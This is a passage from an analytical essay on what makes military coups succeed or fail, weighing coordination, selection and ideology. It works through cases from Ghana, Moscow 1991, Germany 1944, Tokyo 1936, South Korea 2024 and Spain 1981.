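| Europe | 15 | 60% | 48% | 27% |

Outside Europe, the expected and actual rates are almost the same. Asian coups succeed more often than African ones mainly because insiders lead more of them. Europe had four successes rather than the roughly seven this calculation predicts, but with only 15 attempts the difference could be luck.

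But rank and position do not prove that coordination is the cause. A defence minister can reach the president's office without fighting. Troops may also follow a chief of staff's orders out of habit, before they realise that a coup is under way. And senior officers may have more supporters, as the election account would predict. Combat officers' weak record counts against a theory based purely on firepower, but it is compatible with several other explanations.

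### Plotters choose their moment

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) offers a different explanation for success rates, and it affects almost every comparison of this kind. Plotters wait, then act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the coups that researchers study are not a random sample. The success rate then reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and reveals little about the strength of the governments they attack.

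Plotters with as much to gain as to lose should move once their chance of success reaches 50 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for an officer deciding whether to join. If every group of plotters is like this, about half of all coups will succeed, whether governments are weak or strong. A stronger government will face fewer coups, because plotters will reach a 50 per cent chance less often, but the coups it does face will succeed just as often. Capozza argues that this is why the success rate has stayed near one half as attempts have become rarer.

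The difference between elite and combat officers might then come from their stakes. A success rate of 76 per cent fits plotters who stand to lose about three times as much as they could gain, while a rate of 29 per cent fits plotters who could gain about two and a half times as much as they might lose. This is plausible because a chief of staff already has money, status and influence, and a captain with a grievance has much less. On this reading, generals succeed more often because they are more cautious, and the figures don't measure how well they coordinate others.

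Selection can also hide the effect of popularity. Suppose public support adds 20 percentage points to any plot's chance of success, and all plotters wait until their chance is 50 per cent. Popular plotters can move with fewer troops, while unpopular ones have to win over more units first. Both kinds then succeed half the time. A researcher who compared them would conclude that popularity makes no difference, although it adds 20 points in every case. The same would happen with tanks, or with a general's skill at persuading colleagues. Singh's finding that neither firepower nor popularity explains the outcomes in his data therefore doesn't show that they are unimportant.

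A related problem is that comparing coups with and without a successful broadcast overstates the broadcast's effect. Plotters who reach the main radio station have usually beaten or bypassed its guards, so their coup was probably going well already, and whatever got them into the station also accounts for some of their success. A broadcast is also not enough by itself, since the plotters in Turkey in 2016 seized a television station and lost.

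Capozza's argument is strictly correct only if a plot's prospects improve gradually and the plotters see them clearly. But an opportunity may arrive suddenly, for example when a president flies abroad. Suppose plotters will accept any chance of success of at least 30 per cent, and each sudden opportunity is equally likely to offer any chance from zero to 100 per cent. They will then accept chances between 30 and 100 per cent and win 65 per cent of the time on average. Other plotters move too early because they learn that the police are about to arrest them. Combat officers may also misjudge their chances because they know less than generals about the rest of the army. A success rate therefore depends on the plotters' luck and information as well as their willingness to take risks.

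Capozza's model in *When Coups Win* still treats a coup as a coordination problem among members of the elite, whose influence depends on their arms, their command and how close they are to the centre of power. A crowd gains no influence from its size alone. Capozza disputes the idea that uncommitted people always do best to wait. If the winners purge everyone on the losing side, officers have a reason to commit early. A reputation for savagery can therefore help plotters, but only up to a point, because few people want to join a junta that might purge them next.

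### Fitting a coordination model to the record

Baker and colleagues tried to estimate the coordination model directly from coup data. They used the Cline Center's list from 1950 to 2021 and grouped events by country and year, which gave 839 country-years with coup activity. A coup succeeded in 376 of these. Estimating the model requires data on how many people took part, which coup lists rarely record. Instead, they treated events labelled as popular as strong attacks, with at least 90 per cent participation, and events labelled as conspiracies as weak ones, with at most 10 per cent.

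| How the model classes the event | Country-years | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ("conspiracy") | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 559 | 305 | 55% |
| Strong ("popular") | 82 | 71 | 87% |

The zero in the top row follows from a definition, so it doesn't support the idea that participation decides coups. The Cline Center (2020) sorts events by outcome into successful coups, unrealised attempts and "thwarted conspiracies". A conspiracy in this sense is a plot that the authorities stopped, so it could not have succeeded, whatever its size. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv that copies out the Cline Center's definitions, gives the wording as a plot "discovered and disrupted in the planning stages". The 198 cases show that plots fail when the authorities stop them early, but they aren't evidence of what happens when few soldiers join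 an open coup.

Without them, the overall success rate rises from 45 to 59 per cent, and the remaining comparison is between 55 and 87 per cent. Even this gap is doubtful evidence. According to the same draft, the Cline Center defines a popular revolt partly as a rebellion that overthrows a leader or forces a resignation, which would make success part of that label too. The 11 failures show that the coders did not apply the definition strictly. The label also refers to crowds of civilians, so it is a poor measure of how many soldiers took part. People may also protest because they can already see that the government is falling.

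Some of the model's other results bear on popularity. Coup attempts are more common in countries that are poorer, growing more slowly or less democratic, and in those that have had more protests. But Baker and colleagues find little sign that income or growth directly affects whether a government survives an attempt. This suggests that discontent helps explain why coups begin more than how they end. The survival estimates are much less precise, though, because they use only the few hundred country-years with a coup attempt, out of thousands.

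They also used the model to estimate what would have happened if the people involved had been better informed. Coups succeeded in 173 of the 398 country-years in the sample for this exercise. A substantial improvement in the reliability of information (one standard deviation) would have raised that to only 173.4. Coordination errors, meaning strong attacks that fail or weak ones that succeed, would have fallen from 0.75 per cent of cases to 0.35 per cent, or from three cases to between one and two. All three were strong attacks that failed, because the definition of a conspiracy ruled out any weak attack that succeeded.

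None of this tests the power of a broadcast, because the information in the model is private. The theory also gives no strong reason to expect that more accurate private information would help plotters more than governments. Baker and colleagues assumed that coups are coordination games and measured the parts of that model, but did not compare it with a battle or an election model.

Baker and colleagues' model also conflicts with Capozza's. In theirs, a coup begins whenever its likely benefits are positive, however strong the government is. In Capozza's, plotters consider the government's strength and wait. This difference might explain an odd result in Baker and colleagues' model: governments with more safeguards against coups appear weaker when a coup comes. Raising the safeguards by one standard deviation increases the number of successful coups in the simulation by 16 per cent. Baker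 and colleagues suggest that threatened governments adopt more safeguards. Safeguards may also deter weaker plots, so that only the stronger ones appear in the data.

### Inside two coups

Events during a coup are better evidence, because selection can't explain them so easily. The plotters have already chosen their moment, so if the army changes direction afterwards, something since then must have caused it. Singh examined eight attempts in this way, one in the Soviet Union in August 1991 and seven in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. The Ghanaian chapters draw on hundreds of hours of interviews, according to Good Authority.

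One of the Ghanaian coups brought Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings to power on 4 June 1979. He had led a small, failed rising against the military government on 15 May. The government tried him in public, and the press reported what he had said about corruption among senior officers. On 4 June, junior soldiers freed him from his cell, and he announced on state radio that the ranks had taken over the country, although they had not yet done so. The army's commander, Major General Neville Odartey-Wellington, led loyal troops against them and died in the fighting. The government still fell, and Rawlings became head of state.

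The two risings had the same leader and opponent and took place within three weeks of each other. The trial made Rawlings a hero to many soldiers, which fits the popularity theory, but it also let each soldier know that the others had heard of him. The soldiers then all heard from the broadcast at once that a rising had begun and was supposedly winning. Rawlings's claim to be winning was false when he made it but soon became true, which is what Singh means by "making a fact".

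Fighting also mattered, because the death of the army's commander removed the person best placed to organise resistance. The remaining loyal officers would have seen it as a sign of who was likely to win. The case shows how quickly soldiers can move behind a leader whose first attempt failed, but it doesn't separate the effect of coordination from those of firepower and popularity.

Individual officers were in real danger. In Singh's account, retold in Good Authority, Major Abubakar Sulemana jumped out of a window in a sleeveless T-shirt and shorts to avoid being shot by Rawlings, and sprained his ankle. An officer in that position has good reason to think about who is winning, whatever his politics, which fits what most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh.

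The Soviet coup is a clearer test of whether firepower decides coups, because if it does, the plotters should have won easily. On 19 August 1991, a committee announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that it was taking charge. Its members included the vice-president, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior, so they controlled the army, the police and the secret service. They sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed them from the parliament building, backed by a growing crowd and a few tank crews who had changed sides.

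The committee did not look like the winner. It had not arrested Yeltsin, who climbed onto a tank outside the parliament and denounced the coup. State television, which the committee supposedly controlled, showed him doing it on the evening news. At the committee's televised press conference, the vice-president's hands visibly shook. An officer watching in a distant garrison could see that the plotters had lost control of events in central Moscow, and could be fairly sure that officers in other garrisons had seen the same pictures.

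Yeltsin's side added to this impression with what Orbach, following Singh, describes as an extensive campaign of misinformation, which portrayed the plotters as decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The committee planned to storm the parliament but called off the attack at the last moment because its members had become almost certain that their troops would disobey. Nobody knows how many units would in fact have obeyed. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

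Popularity is harder to rule out. Yeltsin had won a presidential election two months earlier, and soldiers who liked him had a reason to refuse to attack him, so Moscow also fits the theory that coups work like elections. But the false reports about how many soldiers had deserted fit coordination better, because they would have made little difference to soldiers who were simply following their own preferences.

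### Can ideology override expectations?

Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks Singh dismissed ideology too quickly. He objects partly to the sample. By starting in 1950, Singh left out the coups of interwar Europe, China's warlord period and 1930s Japan, and ended up with mostly African and Latin American cases. Seven of the eight coups he studied closely took place in Ghana. Orbach wonders whether the conclusions describe Africa, or even just Ghana, more than coups in general.

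In the regional figures above, the gap between insiders and outsiders predicts success rates about as well in Asia and the Americas as in Africa, so the pattern does not seem to be peculiar to Africa. But the figures can't show whether soldiers in those regions chose sides for the reasons Ghanaian officers gave. They also leave out everything before 1950, the period in which Orbach finds his two main counterexamples.

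On 20 July 1944, a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb and take over the state. For some hours it was unclear whether he had survived. According to Orbach, the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers in the early afternoon. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations. Later that afternoon, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even supporters of the conspiracy began to desert it.

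The timing is evidence against seeing the coup as a simple election. Many officers changed sides between lunchtime and evening, though their political views presumably stayed the same. The news had changed, and so had their expectations of how everyone else would respond to it.

Orbach argues that the news could have this effect only because of Nazi ideology. Both sides believed that ordinary soldiers admired Hitler too much to follow any general against him while he lived. The plotters kept claiming that the whole army supported them, but this was no longer credible once people knew that Hitler was alive. In another country, a president who survived an assassination attempt might still have lost the army. Plotters can't create whatever expectations they want, because officers judge each announcement by what they already believe about their colleagues.

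The Tokyo rising of February 1936 raises the same problem more strongly. The rebels said they were rescuing the emperor from his "traitorous advisors". But he ordered the army to suppress them, and told his generals he would lead the Imperial Guard against them himself if the army did not act. Orbach argues that nobody with influence could support the rising after that, because the army regarded the emperor's authority as divine.

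Ideology is a rival to coordination only if officers would refuse to join a side they thought was wrong even when they were certain it would win. Some Japanese officers may well have felt that way about defying the emperor, but his order could also have worked on officers who had no such scruples. Suppose that an officer gains as much from backing a successful coup as he loses from backing a failed one, and that a coup needs 30 of an army's 100 units. Under the formula for the winning threshold, the coup succeeds because 30 per cent is below one half. Now suppose that the emperor's order binds 50 of the commanders absolutely. The coup still needs 30 units, but they must all come from the other 50 commanders. That is 60 per cent of those still free to choose, which is above one half, so the coup fails. Those 50 could carry out the coup by themselves, but each is too unsure of the rest to try.

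In this example ideology directly determines what the believers do and also changes what everyone else expects. The second effect depends on publicity, because the unbelievers have to know that the believers have heard the order. Although the army already revered the emperor, some officers could waver on the first day because, until he spoke, they could not be sure which side that reverence would help.

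Orbach's cases therefore refute the claim that ideology doesn't matter, at least in the blunt form he reports. They do less damage to the coordination account, because Singh also allowed for civilians with strong influence over officers, and an emperor whom the army regards as divine would surely qualify. But this defence makes the theory harder to use, since predicting how officers would respond to a broadcast from the palace would require knowing how many of them are believers and how many believers the others think there are.

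Anderson argues more broadly that countries where bloodless coups have become routine need a different analysis from a country like Chile in 1973, where the coup against Salvador Allende broke completely with what people regarded as legitimate. Officers in a country with a long run of coups have seen how earlier ones ended and can guess how their colleagues will react to the next. Chilean officers in 1973 had much less precedent to guide them, and would have had to rely more on what they knew of one another's convictions and on their own commanders' orders.

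## How do soldiers decide whom to obey?

Most soldiers obey their usual commander until something makes them doubt that person's authority. What they do next depends on their rank as well as their beliefs. Expectations about which side will win matter most to officers who know that a contest is under way but cannot settle it themselves. Generals can often decide the outcome if they act together, while privates may not know that there are sides to choose between.

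### What each rank can see and do

Other officers will copy the decision of a general who has troops. In the earlier example, a coup that would otherwise have failed succeeded because a general with 30 units joined first, where the others could see it. Generals can also phone one another to ask what they intend, but each has a reason to hide their plans until the others have revealed theirs.

A battalion commander, usually a lieutenant colonel with several hundred soldiers, can rarely change the outcome nationwide, but may command the troops outside parliament. Orders come by radio or telephone from a superior who may have joined the plotters, and the commander has little time to check. The commander controls which orders reach the troops and how quickly, so a coup can stall at this level without anyone openly refusing to take part.

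Most of what a conscript knows about a mission comes from his sergeant. Soldiers who think they are on an exercise are not choosing a side, so the coordination account does not apply to them until they learn that they are taking part in a coup. On the fourth day of the Tokyo rising of February 1936, the army broadcast an appeal to the enlisted men among the rebels. The announcer accepted that they had followed their officers in good faith and told them that the emperor had now ordered them back to barracks, and most of them went.

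### Obedience, fear and friends

A soldier's immediate superior has a large advantage over anyone else who wants the soldier's loyalty. Soldiers train for years to follow that person's orders, and they can be punished at once for disobeying. The threat of immediate punishment gives them less reason to worry about who will govern next month. In Bolivia in 2003, when the president sent the army against protesters, at least one frontline soldier was shot for refusing orders.

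Training and loyalty don't guarantee obedience. Eric Hundman and Sarah Parkinson compared an officer in the Sino-French War of 1883 to 1885 with another in the Lebanese civil war of 1975 to 1989. Both disobeyed in similar ways, and Hundman and Parkinson trace this to the social networks each man identified with besides the army. They think one commander's disobedience needs a different explanation from the desertion of a whole unit.

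The best evidence on individual motives comes from deserters. For *Going on the run*, Albrecht and Koehler (2018) interviewed men who had left the Syrian army during the civil war and were living in Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon. Moral objections to the war built up over time, but fear for their own safety did more to make them leave. Neither the chance to slip away during fighting nor having a safe place to go explained their decisions. The interviews could not include soldiers who stayed despite the same objections and fear, or those who died trying to escape, so they may overstate how often fear leads to desertion.

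Few of these soldiers decided alone. In *From disaffection to desertion*, Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl (2016) describe desertion as something a soldier coordinates with the people closest to him. Soldiers already had opinions about whether the risk was worth taking, but their friends and relatives persuaded them to act. Their decisions depended on what those people told them and whether they could make sense of the information they had, while close ties alone made little difference.

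This seems to conflict with Barberà and Jackson's result that contact with a few others may leave everyone unwilling to revolt. The difference is probably the number of people required. A coup might need 40 of an army's 100 units, and a soldier who talks to two friends learns almost nothing about the other units. An escape might need only those two friends and a driver, so the same conversation can be enough to decide whether to go. Private networks may therefore be much better at helping soldiers leave an army than at helping them change its side.

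Comrades can also keep a soldier from deserting. Theodore McLauchlin, in *Trust, Mistrust, and Desertion in Civil Wars*, argues that units keep fighting because of a norm of cooperation, in which each soldier will fight if the others do. This is a coordination game on the scale of a platoon. Soldiers have trouble knowing whether the norm still holds, because those looking for a chance to leave feign enthusiasm. McLauchlin also describes armed groups with so little trust that their members judge one another by faction or stereotype. Officers in a divided army may do the same during a coup, guessing a colleague's side from his region, religion or academy class because they lack better information.

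### Refusing to fire

Soldiers are often reluctant to shoot their own side or unarmed civilians, and a government that depends on force may fall when they refuse. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) examines ten cases between 2000 and 2011 in which huge, mostly peaceful crowds demanded a leader's removal, the police could not cope, and the leader ordered the army to act. Seven armies refused (Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt) and three obeyed (Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain). None of the ten seized power by itself.

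| Condition | Armies that refused (of 7) | Armies that obeyed (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought that policing crowds was not the army's job | 7 | 0 |
| Put duty to the people above duty to the government | 6 | 0 |
| Unhappy with pay, budgets or equipment | 5, and 2 in part | 0 |
| Had no legal authority for the order | 4 | 0 |
| Held back by divisions within the forces | 3 | 0 |

Ten cases can't support all five explanations equally, even though the pattern is neat. If the ten outcomes were shuffled at random, all three divided armies would fall among the seven refusals 29 per cent of the time, and all four armies without legal authority would do so 17 per cent of the time. Chance could easily produce either result. It is unlikely to explain the first row, where the figure is under 1 per cent, although Pion-Berlin and colleagues knew how each case had ended when they classified it. They also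 counted armies' public statements as evidence of motive, but an army that announces it will never fire on the people is partly explaining its decision and partly just making it known.

Grievances over money were common among the armies that refused to obey. Serbian soldiers resented large pay rises for the police, and soldiers in Georgia and Argentina took second jobs. By contrast, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had ties to more than 100 companies, with estimated revenues of over $12 billion a year. Poor pay is also a familiar motive for coups, so a grievance can make soldiers less willing to defend a government, but it doesn't determine whether they attack it or stay at home.

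In the divided armies, some loyal soldiers stood aside because they were reluctant to fight other soldiers. Some units in Ukraine and Georgia were ready to defend the president until they realised that they might have to fight units that had refused to do so. In Serbia, about 100 current and former members of an elite parachute brigade let protesters take over the parliament and the state television station, while loyal soldiers stood back and watched. Soldiers could stand aside without agreeing with the protesters if they cared more about avoiding a battle inside the army than about saving the president.

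Whether an army consisted of conscripts or volunteers made no clear difference. The forces in Iran and Bolivia used violence even though they included conscripts, who might be expected to sympathise with crowds of people their own age, while Argentina's volunteers refused. Bahrain's rulers relied on an overwhelmingly Sunni volunteer force to protect them from a mostly Shia population. Who the soldiers were and whom they identified with probably mattered more than how the army recruited them.

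Belief in the law had a weaker effect than belief in the army's purpose. Leaders in Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador could claim legal authority for using troops, but their armies refused anyway. Belief in a leader or a cause could be a strong reason to obey. Iran's Revolutionary Guards taught their officers that defying the supreme leader was the same as defying God.

All ten armies faced crowds, and none had to choose between two rival commanders, so applying the findings to coups requires some caution. Reluctance to shoot civilians may matter less in a coup without crowds.

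### Waiting is also a choice

An officer who doubts an order has options besides obeying and openly refusing. He can ask for it in writing, report that the radio is failing, obey its exact words while defeating its purpose, or keep his troops in barracks. Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Military Dissent and Protest*, notes that armies often resist by staying in barracks or avoiding direct clashes with civilians.

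A University of Notre Dame (2021) essay on the Vietnam-era US military borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's list of responses to a bad employer: leave, protest or stay loyal. Soldiers who desert have left, and those who mutiny or sign petitions have protested. Middle courses, such as pretending that vehicles won't start, do not fit neatly into this list. An officer who does this has neither left nor protested, and can later claim to have been loyal to whichever side wins.

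Different types of disloyalty also have different causes. The paper *Disaggregating Defection* separates types that earlier studies had combined. Nonviolent campaigns make only certain types of large-scale loyalty shifts more likely, while desertion and changing sides are more common during violent campaigns. Soldiers can stand by at fairly low risk when a crowd is peaceful, but may have to run or fight when they are under fire.

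Waiting is attractive if latecomers share in the victory. Suppose, in the model of the 100 units, that a joiner's gain b equals the possible loss k, and the plotters promise half of that gain to anyone who joins late. This halves b. An officer should now join at once only if the chance of success is above 67 per cent instead of 50, and the winning threshold falls from 50 units to about 33. Rewarding latecomers therefore makes a coup harder to win. Plotters who threaten to purge them, as Capozza describes, are trying to do the opposite.

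Doing nothing also affects the result directly. A battalion that never arrives helps the government if the plotters needed it to storm a building, and helps the plotters if the government needed it to retake one, whatever its commander intended.

Other officers will also notice when a battalion delays. Suppose half the battalions in an army are reluctant to join a coup, and that nine in ten willing battalions leave barracks within an hour of the order but only three in ten reluctant ones do. A battalion still in barracks after an hour is then about 88 per cent likely to be reluctant, and anyone watching its gate can roughly estimate this. If traffic and missing fuel hold up four in ten willing battalions rather than one in ten, the figure drops to 64 per cent. Such confusion protects a hesitant commander by making the delay harder to interpret, but it also makes the delay less useful to colleagues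 looking for a sign that others are holding back. The Spanish captains general who waited on the night of 23 February 1981 left both sides similarly unsure of their intentions.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so Yoon's attempted self-coup depended on preventing a vote. Yoon has said he only meant to warn a parliament controlled by the opposition. A court found in February 2026 that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026).

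*Martial law commanders all sentenced to prison* (Choi Ki-chul, 2026) gives details of the plan from a later judgment against five senior commanders. Yeo In-hyung, who ran military counterintelligence, had written a memo about arresting 14 prominent people and seizing the election commission's servers. Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defence Command had made notes the day before on sealing off parliament with a counter-terrorism unit. That night Yoon told Lee to send his men into the chamber to carry the members out one by one.

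The special forces under Kwak Jong-keun went furthest. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who commanded their 707th Special Mission Group, led armed troops to parliament. According to Choi's report on his trial (2026), Kim was charged with blockading the building, having windows broken to get inside, and trying to enter the chamber and cut the power.

Other officers slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, operations chief at the Capital Defence Command, later told parliament that he had held back clearance for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. The helicopters arrived about forty minutes late as a result. Asking the purpose of a flight over central Seoul was part of his job, so he had delayed them without refusing an order.

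Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee, testified at the Constitutional Court that Lee ordered him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. Cho said he told Lee that his unit could not do this, suggested that Lee speak to the special forces commander, and told the troops following behind to wait on the far side of a bridge. Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, testified at Yoon's criminal trial that he received a similar order and did not pass it on to his men. Kwak testified that Yoon phoned him and said that parliament did not yet have a quorum and that Kwak's men should break down the door and drag out the people inside.

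Shortly after one in the morning, lawmakers voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew soon afterwards, and Yoon lifted the decree before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their duties. The judges in the commanders' case counted it in Lee's favour that his troops had not used direct force, but they also attributed this to reluctant field commanders and soldiers and to the citizens in their way.

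The officers' accounts should be partly discounted because each suits the setting in which it was given. Singh's Ghanaian officers mostly described themselves as calculating, and a retired officer speaking to a researcher has little to lose by admitting to self-interest. The South Korean officers say they were troubled by what they were told to do, which a witness at an insurrection trial has a strong reason to recall.

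Officers delayed the helicopters within about an hour of the declaration, when the president still commanded the whole army and few people could have predicted that he would lose before dawn. This timing makes the delay look more like caution about an irregular order than a bet on parliament. The withdrawal is ambiguous, because the vote ended the legal basis for martial law and also showed everyone, on live television, that Yoon had failed to stop parliament. Soldiers would have left whether they cared only about the law or only about being on the winning side.

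Courts have since sentenced officers to prison for obeying. The table shows the main sentences, all first-instance, as reported in The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) and Yoon Jun-ho's *Court gives Kim Hyun-tae 12 years over martial law* (2026).

| Officer | Post in December 2024 | Role | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of military counterintelligence | Helped prepare the plan and tried to arrest politicians | 18 |
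| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defence Command | Sent troops to parliament and passed on the order to remove lawmakers | 15 |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of military intelligence | Planned to detain election officials and seize servers | 12 |
| Kim Hyun-tae | Commander, 707th Special Mission Group | Led troops into parliament | 12 |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | Banned political activity and asked police to block access to parliament | 10 |
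| Lee Sang-hyun | Commander, 1st Airborne Special Forces Brigade | Led troops in the blockade | 10 |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the Army Special Warfare Command | Sent the special forces to parliament to stop the vote | 9 |

Park's case is closest to that of an uncommitted general. The court found too little evidence that he had helped plan or prepare martial law before Yoon declared it and made him its commander that night. He went along with it, but he stopped the special forces from using tasers and blank rounds, which the judges counted in his favour. They also gave Lee credit for ordering his men to go unarmed, and Kwak for telling investigators the truth from early on. This leniency is fair, and it is also useful because officers already involved would have little reason to hold back if they expected the same sentence whatever they did after the first hour.

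Some of the former officers tried alongside Kim Hyun-tae were acquitted, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Heavy sentences for former officers who joined insurrection* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that in October judges also cleared two former generals accused of taking part in planning at a fast-food restaurant hours before the declaration.

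Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026. Prosecutors have asked the Seoul High Court for the death penalty on appeal, and it will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In a separate case on 4 December 2026, the same court cut his 30-year sentence for ordering drone flights over Pyongyang to 23 years. Prosecutors say he wanted to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

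Kim Hyun-tae does not easily fit a theory in which officers follow the winner. Long after Yoon had lost, Kim kept defending martial law, campaigned with a far-right YouTuber for Yoon's return, and stood in local elections. Park Se-yeol (2026), in *Former 707th commander Kim Hyun-tae gets 12 years*, reports that the judges criticised Kim for showing no remorse and for mocking the justice system. He may have hoped for a political career, but an officer concerned mainly with limiting his losses would have copied Kwak.

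### Would soldiers refuse an unlawful order?

The South Korean officers had to decide within minutes whether an order was lawful. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty American service members how they would handle such a decision, and published its first results in August 2025. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80 per cent understood that they had a moral and legal duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered not to. Only 9 per cent said they would obey any order, according to The College Fix's *Taking cue from congressional Dems, UMass scholars ponder legality*.

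*When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025), an Asia Times article by Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and Geraldine Santoso, reports that fewer respondents, just over 40 per cent, gave specific, unprompted examples of orders they would refuse. The most common example was harming civilians, at 26 per cent, and another 15 per cent named other violations, such as torturing prisoners.

Orders in a coup often look much milder than these examples. Guarding a television station or closing a road to parliament harms nobody at first, and a soldier may not know that the purpose is illegal. Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty* explains that troops learn to obey and get little training in legal detail, yet courts can punish them for following an order that was "manifestly unlawful". That standard works well for a massacre but less well for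 the first hour of a coup, when the plotters usually claim to be acting legally.

Soldiers also disagree about which law counts. Good Good Good's *4 out of 5 US troops surveyed understand their duty to disobey* reports that, among troops who explained how they would recognise an illegal order, more cited international law than US law. Some expected new domestic laws to permit acts they would still regard as crimes. Both sides in a coup may issue decrees, so two conscientious officers could refuse opposite orders.

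In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls whether troops would disobey a "murkier question". Survey respondents risk nothing by answering, and they know which answer sounds honourable. They also answer alone, whereas a soldier given a real order can see how the rest of the platoon reacts. If nobody else objects, the soldier may conclude that the order is acceptable or that refusing would achieve nothing. Eighty soldiers in a hundred could privately recognise their duty to refuse and all still obey, each supposing that the others would. Publishing the survey result may do slightly more to prevent this than soldiers' knowledge of their duty, because they would learn what their colleagues think.

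### When the likely winner matters most

Soldiers' expectations about what others will do have the most influence when an army is divided and no single officer can decide the outcome. In Georgia and Ukraine, for example, units that had been willing to act gave up defending their presidents when they saw that others would resist.

A united high command cannot choose a side by predicting who will win, because the outcome depends largely on its own choice. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that the president fell in all seven of their cases of refusal, between 8 and 37 days after the protests began. They suggest that some of these armies may have gambled on the president losing and expected gratitude from the next government. But where the generals agreed among themselves, as in Tunisia, their own refusal did much to cause the president's fall. Their view of the army's purpose, their pay and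 their dislike of shooting civilians could therefore influence the decision more.

Further down the chain of command, obedience also depends on what the order is. An officer willing to guard a crossroads for whichever side looks stronger may refuse to fire into a crowd for either. Committed believers such as Kim Hyun-tae may stay with a losing side, and soldiers who don't know that a coup is happening will follow their sergeant.

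Respect for the law is harder to distinguish from a bet on the winner, because courts seldom try the winners. If Yoon had succeeded, the seven officers in the table would probably have kept their posts, and Colonel Cho might have been tried instead. Even an officer in Seoul who cared nothing for the constitution had a good reason to follow it if he expected the judges to keep their jobs.

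## Why did the 1981 coup in Spain fail?

The coup depended on a claim that King Juan Carlos was behind it. Senior officers could check this by telephone, and the plotters lost the units they needed most when those officers learned it was false. Most of the army had already decided to stay in barracks by the time the king's television broadcast, the best-known event of the night, went out.

General Francisco Franco won the civil war of 1936 to 1939 and ruled Spain until he died in 1975. His chosen successor as head of state, King Juan Carlos, and the prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, then used Franco's laws to introduce democracy. Many officers resented the legalisation of the Communist Party and the new powers of the regions. The Basque separatist group ETA, which killed 93 people in 1980, also targeted officers. According to Charles Powell's *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain* (2019),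 ETA and far-left groups murdered about 300 soldiers, civil guards and police between the 1977 election and the coup. Suárez resigned in late January 1981, with the economy in trouble and his party breaking up. The Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, was due to vote on his successor, Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo, on 23 February.

### Three plotters with different aims

General Alfonso Armada, who had run the king's household until 1977, wanted to become prime minister of a coalition that included the Socialists and Communists, and he hoped to make this look legal. Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch commanded one of the army's eleven regions as captain general of Valencia. He was a devout monarchist who disliked the new constitution. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero belonged to the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, and wanted the army to take over. A court had sentenced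 him to only seven months for plotting in 1978 to seize the cabinet.

Armada visited Milans in November 1980 and January 1981, and led him to believe that the king wanted Suárez replaced. Milans then persuaded the other conspirators to put Armada's scheme ahead of their own. According to Pinilla García (2025), in *El desenlace del 23-F a través de la teoría de juegos*, Milans did not tell them who would sit in the new government, because hardliners like Tejero would not have risked their lives to put Communists in the cabinet.

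The Supreme Court later described a single plan with four parts. Tejero would take the deputies hostage, and Milans would bring out his troops in Valencia. The Brunete Armoured Division, the army's strongest unit, would occupy Madrid. Armada would go to the palace and press the king to accept what had happened. The plotters expected the other captains general to follow once they saw these actions.

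### The night of 23 February

At 6:23 p.m. Tejero reached Congress with about 320 civil guards. The police outside let him through because they thought it was an anti-terrorist operation. Roughly half of the guards burst into the chamber, fired at the ceiling and took the government and 350 deputies hostage. Tejero shouted that he was acting "in the name of the King".

Milans declared a state of emergency in his region at 6:45. He banned political activity, imposed a curfew and put tanks on the streets of Valencia. He said in his proclamation that he would keep order until he received instructions from the king.

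The Brunete division was preparing to move on Madrid. Its former commander, General Luis Torres Rojas, had travelled across Spain to lead it and told the officers that the king supported the rising. The current commander, General José Juste, had his doubts. When he spoke to the king's secretary, Sabino Fernández Campo, he asked whether Armada was at the palace. Fernández Campo replied that Armada was neither there nor expected. In his testimony, which appeared in Diario16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981), he recalled Juste answering that this changed the situation. Juste then stood his units down. (Fernández Campo testified that he had called Juste, while in Charles Powell's account Juste called the palace.)

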